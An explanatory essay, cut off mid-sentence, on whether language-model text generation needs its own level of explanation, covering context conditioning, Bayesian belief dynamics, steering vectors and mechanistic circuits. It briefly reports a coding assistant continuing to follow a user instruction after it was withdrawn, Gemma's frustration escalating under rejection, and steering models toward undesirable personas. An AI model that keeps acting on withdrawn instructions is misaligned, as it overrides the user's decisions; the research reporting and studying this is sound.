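# Does text generation in large language models need its own level of explanation?

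## How a language model generates text, and what a level of explanation is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers designed this procedure, so we know how it works, but how much it explains is less clear. A model's replies can keep to one tone or habit for thousands of tokens, sometimes after whatever prompted it has gone. Researchers have explained this persistence by the preceding text, by components inside the network, and by the stability of the pattern itself. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly (2026) framed this as a question about levels of explanation, which are the distinct kinds of answer to "why?" questions about a single system.

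### A chatbot that keeps apologising

Gemma is a family of language models from Google. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version number puzzles with no solution and flatly rejected every attempt with replies such as "No, that's not right." Gemma's early replies contained at most a polite apology. Another model scored each reply for expressed frustration on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. The worst replies turned into capitals, broken grammar and rows of crying emoji. Over 70% of Gemma's eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

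One explanation for why the eighth reply reads like that is the text that precedes it. When the experimenters kept the rejections but replaced the model's own earlier replies with a placeholder, only about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the ordinary set-up. When they kept the replies but replaced the rejections with neutral prompts such as "Continue", the scores stayed flat. The rejections seem to start the rise in scores, and the model's own apologies seem to make it much steeper once they are in the conversation.

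We can also explain the apologies by what happens inside the network. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies, one calm and one frustrated, to make calm replies more probable. The share of replies with high frustration scores fell from 35% to 0.3%. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all the layers, while training only the layers from 40 onward had little effect. Much of the processing that produces the apologies therefore happens in the middle of the network, well before the stage that picks words.

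The remaining candidate is the stability of the pattern itself. The experimenters took extremely frustrated replies, cut the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had several models continue from there. The retrained Gemma, which hardly ever entered this state unaided, still scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations, and no model consistently returned to calm. A state that a model rarely enters and seldom leaves may seem stable, but the rate was roughly the same for the base model, which has no chat training and simply continues whatever text it receives. That comparison fits the simpler reading that frustrated text makes more frustrated text probable, with nothing further to explain.

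Gemma's reason for apologising had not quite gone either, because the rejections stayed in the conversation. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes a cleaner case. A user asks a coding assistant to define an extra function, audit_log, in every solution, and later withdraws the request. Several turns later, the assistant still defines the function, sometimes right beside a comment that it has been removed. The behaviour continues after the reason for it has gone, but the case is hard to interpret because the old instruction and solutions are still there for the model to process.

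### The generation loop

Software first cuts the text into tokens, and the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector begins the token's residual stream, the vector that the network carries for each token from layer to layer and that every layer reads and adds to. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one step as

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

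where x(ℓ) is the residual stream after ℓ layers and f is the contribution of the next layer, each layer having an f of its own. Two operations make up f. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Models have between 6 and about 100 layers, and one run through all of them is a forward pass.

At the end of the pass the network converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

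p(token v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), with the sum over all tokens w

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 1. At T = 1, the more likely token has a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the model pick less likely tokens more often.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The whole loop comes down to one rule, applied over and over:

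p(next token | whole context)

Generating text in this way is called autoregressive conditioning. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and the model stores no separate record of an apologetic tone, so an apology at token 200 can influence token 900 only through the context.

In practice, the model does keep some intermediate results between steps. At every layer, attention computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and takes in a weighted mixture of the values. Because attention at each token uses only the text up to that point, a token's keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step. The cache reduces computation but adds no information, because the weights and the text together determine its contents.

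That holds as long as nobody alters the cache. Kelly cites a 2025 experiment by Belitsky and colleagues in which a single change to the cache shifted a model's reasoning over many later steps. After such a change, two runs with the same text can have different probabilities for the next token, so the rule stays true only if "whole context" includes the cache. Nobody alters the cache this way in ordinary use, so this matters mostly for designing experiments.

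### Two sequences, one word

In writing about language models, "trajectory" can mean either the sequence of states over the layers of a single forward pass or the sequence of states over the tokens a model generates. Farid calls these two clocks, the layer clock and the generation clock. The model runs through all its layers for each token it generates, so a 400-token reply from a 60-layer model takes 400 generation steps, each with 60 layer steps.

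For a given text, the path through a language model's layers is short and fixed, and each step applies a different function. The path over generated tokens applies the same function each time, with a random draw at each step, and can continue for as long as the operator allows. Its state is the entire context, which only grows, so the process never returns exactly to an earlier state. When people call a mode of generated text stable, they mean that the recent tokens stay similar in some respect, which someone has to choose.

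Soligo and colleagues took measurements in Gemma both across tokens and across layers. They converted the residual stream into logits partway up the network and averaged the logits of about 1,200 emotion words. Over the 12,000 tokens of one conversation, the reading for anger was high from early on and gave way to sadness by the end. Across the layers at chosen moments, the readings for negative emotions were highest in the middle of the network, even 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional word appeared.

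In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues use "trajectory" to mean the path through a model's layers, treating inference as a series of refinements from one layer to the next. Kelly's proposal is mainly about the path through generated tokens. Because every new token starts again at the bottom layer, a finding about one path does not apply to the other without further argument. Kelly acknowledges this for one of the mathematical results he uses.

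### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs. To build one for apology, a researcher would collect activations from apologetic and unapologetic text and fit a rule that separates them, usually a weighted sum. The probe then gives a score at every token of a new reply. Kelly proposes using such a score to define the degree to which a model occupies a mode. Damirchi and colleagues warn that such linear probes can pick up surface word patterns, and a probe that has learned to spot "sorry" adds little to reading the text. The word is also a poor sign of anything deeper. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined replies to users who had disagreed with a model and found that 58.7% of the replies with an apology still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those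 without one.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while the model runs, whereas a probe only reads them. The weights stay unchanged. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains, steering relies on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. A common recipe, used in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), is to record activations on text that evokes an emotion, subtract those on neutral text, and add the difference during generation. A gentler variant in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) changes the component along one direction only when it falls below a set minimum, and then raises it to that minimum. This variant worked only when applied at several layers at once. Similarly, *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that when directions taken from probes were used to steer a single layer, later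 layers cancelled the effect. It also found that a push towards one concept, such as sadness, often raised a neighbouring one, such as anger. Kelly has in mind measuring the stability of a mode by the size of the push that ends it, and both findings complicate any such attempt.

### Marr's three levels

Discussions of levels usually start with the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three ways of analysing a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods are entered. The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits added column by column with a carry. The implementational level covers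 the gears or transistors that carry out the procedure. A shop can replace gears with transistors and keep the procedure, or change the procedure and still charge the right total. If the total is wrong, the repair depends on whether the fault is in a worn gear or in the rule for carrying.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level is the best understood, because people chose the training objective, which is to predict the next token. We can use this objective to predict and explain some of a model's behavior without looking inside the network. For example, a model should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, showed this pattern when researchers asked it to count the letters in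 a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29.

Levels in this sense do not depend on size. The carry mechanism is a small part of the till, but we can still ask what it computes, by what procedure, and with which parts. The same questions apply to a single attention head and to an entire network. A description of whole replies is therefore not on a higher level merely because a reply is bigger than a token.

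Levels of explanation are also not time scales. Adding up a day's takings takes longer than adding up one basket, but arithmetic explains both. Farid separates the forward pass and generation from training, a much slower process that changes the weights. One can ask Marr's questions about any of the three. If an apology lasts for a thousand tokens, something in the system changes slowly. Whether that slow change needs its own concepts depends on what they would explain that existing concepts cannot.

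### The dispute

Kelly put the question in this form in a preprint he deposited in a philosophy of science archive on 15 May 2026. The preprint proposes a test and reports no results. There are four positions to consider.

Those who think conditioning is enough hold that the probability of the next token given the whole context, applied repeatedly, already explains any lasting pattern in the text. Those who favour circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that carry out particular computations, reply that these probabilities also need explaining, and that a full account of the components would explain the lasting patterns too. Kelly holds that neither account can express how hard it is to enter or leave a mode, and that generation therefore needs a trajectory level, whose objects are modes, their stability and how difficult it is to move between them. The remaining view is that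 such dynamics may well be real and worth studying, but that the existing levels can already accommodate them.

How much room there is for a new level depends on what the existing levels cover, and papers differ on this. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementational level, alongside individual artificial neurons. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, an earlier companion preprint, counts the network architecture and the hardware as the implementation. He treats circuits as evidence about the algorithm, which he considers the poorly described level. A trajectory through modes might belong to a new level under one scheme and to a neglected part of the algorithmic level under the other.

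## The case that conditioning on context is enough

People who think conditioning is enough can accept that Gemma keeps apologising. Their argument starts from an identity in probability theory and adds claims about which probabilities a trained model is likely to have. The identity is beyond dispute but explains little on its own, so most of the argument depends on those claims.

### From next tokens to whole texts

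The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a sequence into a product. For a text of T tokens,

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A language model computes the factors on the right. Each prediction uses the entire prefix, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes, so the product is exact. If we knew the next-token probabilities for every possible context, we could calculate the probability of any text and of any property a text might have.

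One such property is how long a habit lasts. If a model follows one apologetic sentence with another 90% of the time, whatever came earlier, the chance of ten more in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and an average run lasts ten sentences. If that probability rises to 99%, the chance of ten more is about 90%, and an average run lasts a hundred sentences. A modest change in a conditional probability can therefore make a brief habit last for the whole reply.

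The identity also applies to training. Developers adjust the weights to make each next token in a large body of text more probable, and by the chain rule this makes whole documents more probable. Autoregressive training is exact maximum-likelihood estimation, according to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). So although the model learns one token at a time, training also pushes it to learn longer patterns, including how long an angry letter stays angry.

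This supports the case less than it seems to. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right product is only one possible factorisation. We could write the same distribution from right to left, so the existence of the product doesn't show that text is best understood one token at a time. The chain rule would also hold for a person typing, or for any other source of symbols. And the full list of probabilities is far too long to use, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ contexts of just twenty tokens. To explain anything, defenders of conditioning need a shorter description of the probabilities.

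### What the training task predicts

One way to shorten the list is to ask what the training task rewards. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed this strategy from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored food, so we can infer something about an animal's abilities from the problem it has to solve. Language models have to predict the next word of Internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a common one, as GPT-4 did when it counted letters. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and the probability of the input to have a weaker effect.

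One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding needs no guesswork. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Its mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That message used a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common on the Internet. When reversing a list of words, GPT-4 was 97% accurate for probable answers and 53% accurate for improbable ones.

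These results are for a 2023 model, and training has changed since. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. It did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, although a gap reappeared on harder versions of the sorting and cipher tasks. It was still more accurate when the answer was more probable, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens to do it.

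Prompting can also narrow such gaps. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which has a model write its own instructions for a task, improved cipher decoding most at the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. These results don't show how often current models make such errors. McCoy and colleagues' work matters to the dispute because they worked out a pattern of errors from the training task, without examining any component of the network.

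McCoy and colleagues accept that the method has limits. They did not expect a system's goals to explain all its properties, and they left for future work the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers failed to predict many capabilities and behaviours from the objective, data and architecture. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly objects that describing the training objective identifies the pressure on the system but does not describe the system that results. The objection has some force. Knowing that a model favours probable text does not tell us when it will start apologising in a particular conversation, because what counts as probable changes with the context.

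### In-context learning as inference

Models can pick up a task or a style from examples in the context, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced it to the coherence of training documents. A biography goes on being a biography, so a model that predicts its next sentence well must in effect work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a latent concept. If x is the context, y the continuation and c a concept, then

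p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), with the sum over all concepts c

and, by Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). The last factor, the prior, is how probable the concept was before the model had read anything.

Suppose there are just two concepts, an apologetic writer and a plain one, with prior odds of 1 to 99, and that each apologetic sentence is five times as probable from the apologetic writer. The probability of the apologetic writer is then about 5% after one such sentence, 56% after three, and 97% after five. A model's own sentences count as evidence just as anyone else's do, so a run of apologies makes another apology more probable. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that Gemma's frustration rose much less when they replaced its earlier replies with a placeholder.

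Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset built from latent concepts. Both transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context. Since such different architectures both did so, the structure of the data seems a better explanation of in-context learning than any component specific to transformers. Researchers can also, in principle, estimate a model's prior. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a cipher task whose text gives no real evidence about the shift, so the model's answers reveal which shifts its prior favours.

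A strictly Bayesian account makes further predictions, and some of them fail. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, consider a drug trial in which the order of patients is irrelevant. A model reads the results for 50 patients and predicts the next. Alternatively, it first makes up results for several more patients and then predicts the one after those. Averaged over many repetitions, the two predictions should agree, because invented patients add no information. For observations Z, the requirement is

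p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z₁, …, Z_n)

for every k above zero. This is the martingale property. In three experiments on simple artificial data, Falck and colleagues found violations among models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions could hold steady over short generated sequences and drift over longer ones.

The chain rule still holds despite this result, since a model that drifts has a definite probability for each next token. But the result weakens the simplest theory of where those probabilities come from. The drift also appeared while models were conditioning on their own output, as they do in any long reply.

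### The belief-dynamics model

A looser account keeps the form of Bayes' rule but fits its quantities to what models actually do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this approach to predict the combined effect of examples in the context and of steering. They consider one concept c, such as a persona, and its complement c′, which covers all other behaviour. The model's "belief" in c is the probability it gives to answers that fit the persona. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

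log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the persona. The first term on the right does not depend on the context, so Bigelow and colleagues replace it with a constant, b. This constant is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts unprompted.

The second term is the evidence from N examples, all of which fit the persona. An ideal learner would gain the same amount from each, and the total would grow in proportion to N. Earlier measurements of language models show diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute A/n^α, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up N of these contributions gives approximately

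A · N^(1−α) / (1−α) = γN^(1−α)

where γ stands for A/(1−α). If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many examples.

Steering supplies the remaining term. Assume that the persona corresponds to a direction d in the space of activations, and that a linear probe along d reads off the log-odds. Adding m copies of d to the activations then raises the reading by m times the squared length of d, whatever the text. Since real steering vectors only approximate the true direction, Bigelow and colleagues fit the size of this effect and call it a. A simplified mathematical model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a related result, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength before the softmax rescales them all. The full formula is

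log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of a persona-consistent answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The crossover N* is the number of examples at which the persona reaches even chances. At that point the log-odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and therefore

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the model favours the persona before it has seen any examples.

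With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, N* without steering is (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. Steering at m = 1 lowers it to (4/1.5)², or about 7, and steering at m = −1 raises it to about 28. The probabilities change as follows.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% | 27% |
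| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 62% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | 97% |
| 36 | 3 | 95% | 99% |

Steering always adds 2 to the log-odds here, but its effect on behaviour depends on what the log-odds were before steering. With no examples, it raises the probability of the behaviour by less than two percentage points, and with sixteen examples, it raises it by 38. Behaviour can therefore change suddenly even though the log-odds change smoothly.

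### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether a given statement is something the model would say. Three sets described undesirable personality traits and two described bleak outlooks on life. The context contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, and the researchers measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. They repeated this with 100 random selections of examples for each combination of N and m, and averaged the results. They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the 725 averages for each model and persona.

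To test the predictions, they withheld the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the withheld results. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. For two other models of similar size, the corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 0.97 on both measures (Gemma-2-9B). The larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, and the formula predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models express readily, such as an interest in science.

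The correlations are impressive for a four-parameter formula, but the test was fairly easy. The withheld strengths mostly lay between strengths the formula had been fitted to, and each new persona needed a new fit. The probabilities also run from near 0 to near 1, so almost any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate well with them. The crossover result is more informative because it concerns where the change happens.

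Other limits come from the set-up. The main tests allow only two possibilities, the persona or its absence, although a test with three sentiment labels also gave a high correlation, 0.96. The formula describes averages over many contexts better than individual ones. Steering followed the predicted curve only within a limited range, from −3 to 3 for the three personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B and half that range for the two outlooks. Well beyond that range, the model's answers approached chance. On some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The derivation also assumes that steering one concept does not affect others, but in *Stories in Space*, steering sadness also affected anger.

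A formula that only counts examples also ignores their order. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) handles order by weighting each piece of evidence by its age, so that a learner can favour either recent or early evidence. Order could matter a great deal in a conversation where the user changes course. Bigelow and colleagues only supplied examples that fitted the persona, so their results don't show how a model would abandon it. They also measured single answers after prepared examples, which is quite different from tracking a persona through a thousand generated tokens. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) has since used a version of the formula that leaves out steering to investigate whether models infer structure from the context or copy recent tokens.

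### False first steps

In ordinary generation, a growing share of the context is the model's own work. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a Bayesian account of what this does. They start from a puzzle. Training on next tokens should teach a model to take whole sequences into account, yet studies of activations mostly find information about the next few tokens. On their account, a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model and leaves many replies plausible. The model then relies heavily on its prior, and its first tokens follow a plan that it later drops. As its own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the plan settles. If s is a planned reply and I the prompt, the account is

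p(s | I) ∝ p(I | s) · p(s)

with p(s), the prior, mattering most at the beginning.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B produced lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Each model did this 69 times from different starting heights, always choosing the most probable token. Yan and colleagues then tried to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier positions. Predictions got much worse as the distance between the activations and the guess grew. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, they improved as the list went on, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's. The improvement fits the account, but a model that always chooses the most probable token can fall into a repetitive pattern, which would also make later guesses easier to predict.

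The second experiment had a known correct answer. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and continued the list with 64 of their own. The experimenters then showed them only those generated numbers and asked for another 64. The experiment used seven means between −50 and 50, with 100 runs for each. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own numbers. Within each list, the numbers generally moved towards the true mean after a poor start, sometimes overshooting it first.

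Not all the results were favourable. With a true mean of 30, Llama began further from the mean after its own samples (33.7) than after real ones (29.4), and the same happened with a true mean of −30. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two conditions was statistically significant. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that free text may not behave like lists of numbers.

Their account is in some tension with the test used by Falck and colleagues. The numbers in the second experiment come in no meaningful order, so a consistent Bayesian learner should give the same average at the first generated position as at the twentieth. A list that starts too low and then corrects itself violates the martingale property. The result therefore suggests that a model's behaviour shifts as its own text fills the context, but not in the way an ideal reasoner would update on that text.

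### What is computed and how

Critics can accept all these results and still object that they leave out the explanation. Kelly's complaint that conditioning cannot express how hard a mode is to leave is one version of this objection. A more general version comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, whose distinction between phenomenal and explanatory models *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies to language models. A phenomenal model describes a reliable relation between inputs and outputs, while an explanatory model identifies the parts and activities that produce it. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for example, accurately described how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes but did not specify the mechanism that lets ions through.

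The belief-dynamics formula looks like a phenomenal model in this sense, because different processes could produce the same curve. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) notes that researchers have explained in-context learning both as Bayesian updating and as a form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, carried out implicitly as the model reads. Both would make behaviour adapt steadily to the context. Bigelow and colleagues leave open which algorithm carries out the updating. The formula's steering term also counts against explaining the model's behaviour by the text alone, since steering, like an edit to the key-value cache, changes the probabilities while the text stays the same.

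The defenders' best reply is that a compact law can explain behaviour if it predicts the effects of interventions. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle does not cause one. By contrast, experimenters can set both N and m and watch the model's behaviour change. In the worked example, the model reached even chances because it had read sixteen examples. With nine, it would have had an 18% chance of giving a persona-consistent answer, and steering against the persona at m = −1 would have raised the number needed for even chances to 28. These statements answer "why?" questions, and they would be correct whether the network arrived at its log-odds by Bayesian updating, implicit gradient descent or some other route.

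## The case that circuits are enough

Defenders of circuits want to explain how a network produces its output, so they study its parts. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Researchers test the explanation by changing a part and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### Four conditions

Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such explanations in neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by requiring its explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

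A "model-level" explanation concerns the neural network alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast a model with a system, which is software that contains a model. A model combined with a rule for sampling tokens is already a system. They accept that a system could also have a causal-mechanistic explanation, and they attribute the restriction to models to how the field happened to develop.

An explanation is "ontic" if the things it names really exist in the network. An epistemic explanation may use fictions that make behaviour easier to predict. The "belief" in the belief-dynamics formula could be such a fiction, because the formula would fit just as well if no part of the network stored that quantity.

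A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps. This excludes explanations by correlation, general law or purpose. McCoy and colleagues explained by purpose when they predicted errors from the training task, so their account doesn't qualify, however well it predicts. Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, if a researcher claims that certain components copy a name into the answer, but disabling them makes no difference, that is evidence against the claim.

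Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to produce the right outputs and its intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. They place this matching at Marr's algorithmic level and leave only matrix multiplication and hardware to the implementational level, where Ku and colleagues put circuits.

### The indirect-object circuit

An early and much-cited example comes from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel, each with its own weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name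 99.3% of the time.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other four classes are previous-token heads, induction heads, negative name movers, and backup name movers. Previous-token and induction heads together provide a second way of detecting the repeated name, and negative name movers make the copied name less likely.

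To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique called path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If those paths carried the relevant information, Mary's lead over John should shrink. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the output, and three of them were name movers. In a separate test of whether these heads copy names in general, the name given to a head as input was among its top five candidates over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

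When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, the backup heads, which normally do little, unexpectedly began copying the name in their place. This complicates any test that works by removing parts, since the remaining network may behave differently from the one the researcher set out to study. The model's answer was stable under damage, and Wang and colleagues could identify the components that made it stable, so resistance to disturbance is not, on its own, a reason to look beyond mechanisms.

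However, the circuit was incomplete. It failed Wang and colleagues' hardest test, and they did not analyse the feed-forward blocks, even though the model could not do the task when they disabled all of those after the first layer. The task is also unusually convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, partly because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score.

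### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the mechanistic approach to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and an estimate of how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

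The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked its accuracy by intervening on Claude itself. In one prompt, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

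Lindsey and colleagues' study of poetry bears more directly on long text. They gave Claude a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before Claude had begun the second line. They had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

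They tested this in several ways. First, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", trying each token position in turn. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. Second, they suppressed "rabbit" alone, and the words in the middle of the line changed to suit an ending in "habit". Third, they added a planned word to a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended its line with that word, often changing the whole line to fit. For example, a poem about moonlight that had continued with "the peaceful night" ended with a meadow's "verdant green" instead.

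These results have serious limitations. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Across all the prompts they tried, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter, and they published the successes. Drawing the graphs is also easier than finding something in them. For *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers had a language model rate how interesting 1,000 annotated graphs were, then read the ten it rated highest. They found two worth presenting, one of which suggested planning.

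Replications have been mixed. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the position test on two small open models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the last position before the output raised that word's probability to 46%, while adding it at any other position left the probability at about 0.00000005. The effect was as localised as in Claude, but at a different position. Later experiments showed that intervening at the newline did nothing in these models, which seem to select a rhyme only just before producing it.

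Larger models may plan further ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found that planning improved with size, but that planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters. The newline result is therefore good evidence that a language model can store a plan and use it several words later, but weak evidence about how often models do so.

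### Copying or inferring

Circuits could also explain which parts of the network add up the evidence from examples, which the belief-dynamics formula leaves out. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) intervened on Gemma-2 2B as it learned five tasks from examples in its context. In the lower layers, the model built a representation of each example, influenced by the examples before it. It then combined these representations into information about the task. This is consistent with the claim that models condition on context.

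The two accounts differ on a puzzle in *Belief or Circuitry?*, which tested Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters placed 16 nouns on a hidden map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring, and walked at random from each word to one of its neighbours. The model read the resulting list of words and had to continue it with a valid neighbour. It could work out the map, or it could follow a much simpler rule and repeat whatever came after the current word's previous appearance. Attention heads that carry out this rule are called induction heads. In a 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi argued that the rule is sufficient, because any step copied from the walk is always valid. Disabling the induction heads made the model substantially worse at the task.

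*Belief or Circuitry?* mixed stretches of walks on a grid and a ring and looked for signs that copying alone would not produce. One was that the model seemed more reluctant to adopt the grid, which has 24 connections to the ring's 16, as though it started with a bias against complicated maps. Another was that, when the mixture was even, the experimenters could recover both maps from separate sets of directions in the model's activations. They argued that copying would have blended the two. But the activations matched the ring less closely as the model read more, which is awkward for their argument. Their measure of mismatch for the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828.

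They then intervened. They took pairs of walks that ended on the same word, one on each map, and transplanted the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other. If Δ is the model's preference for neighbours on the donor's map, the effect is

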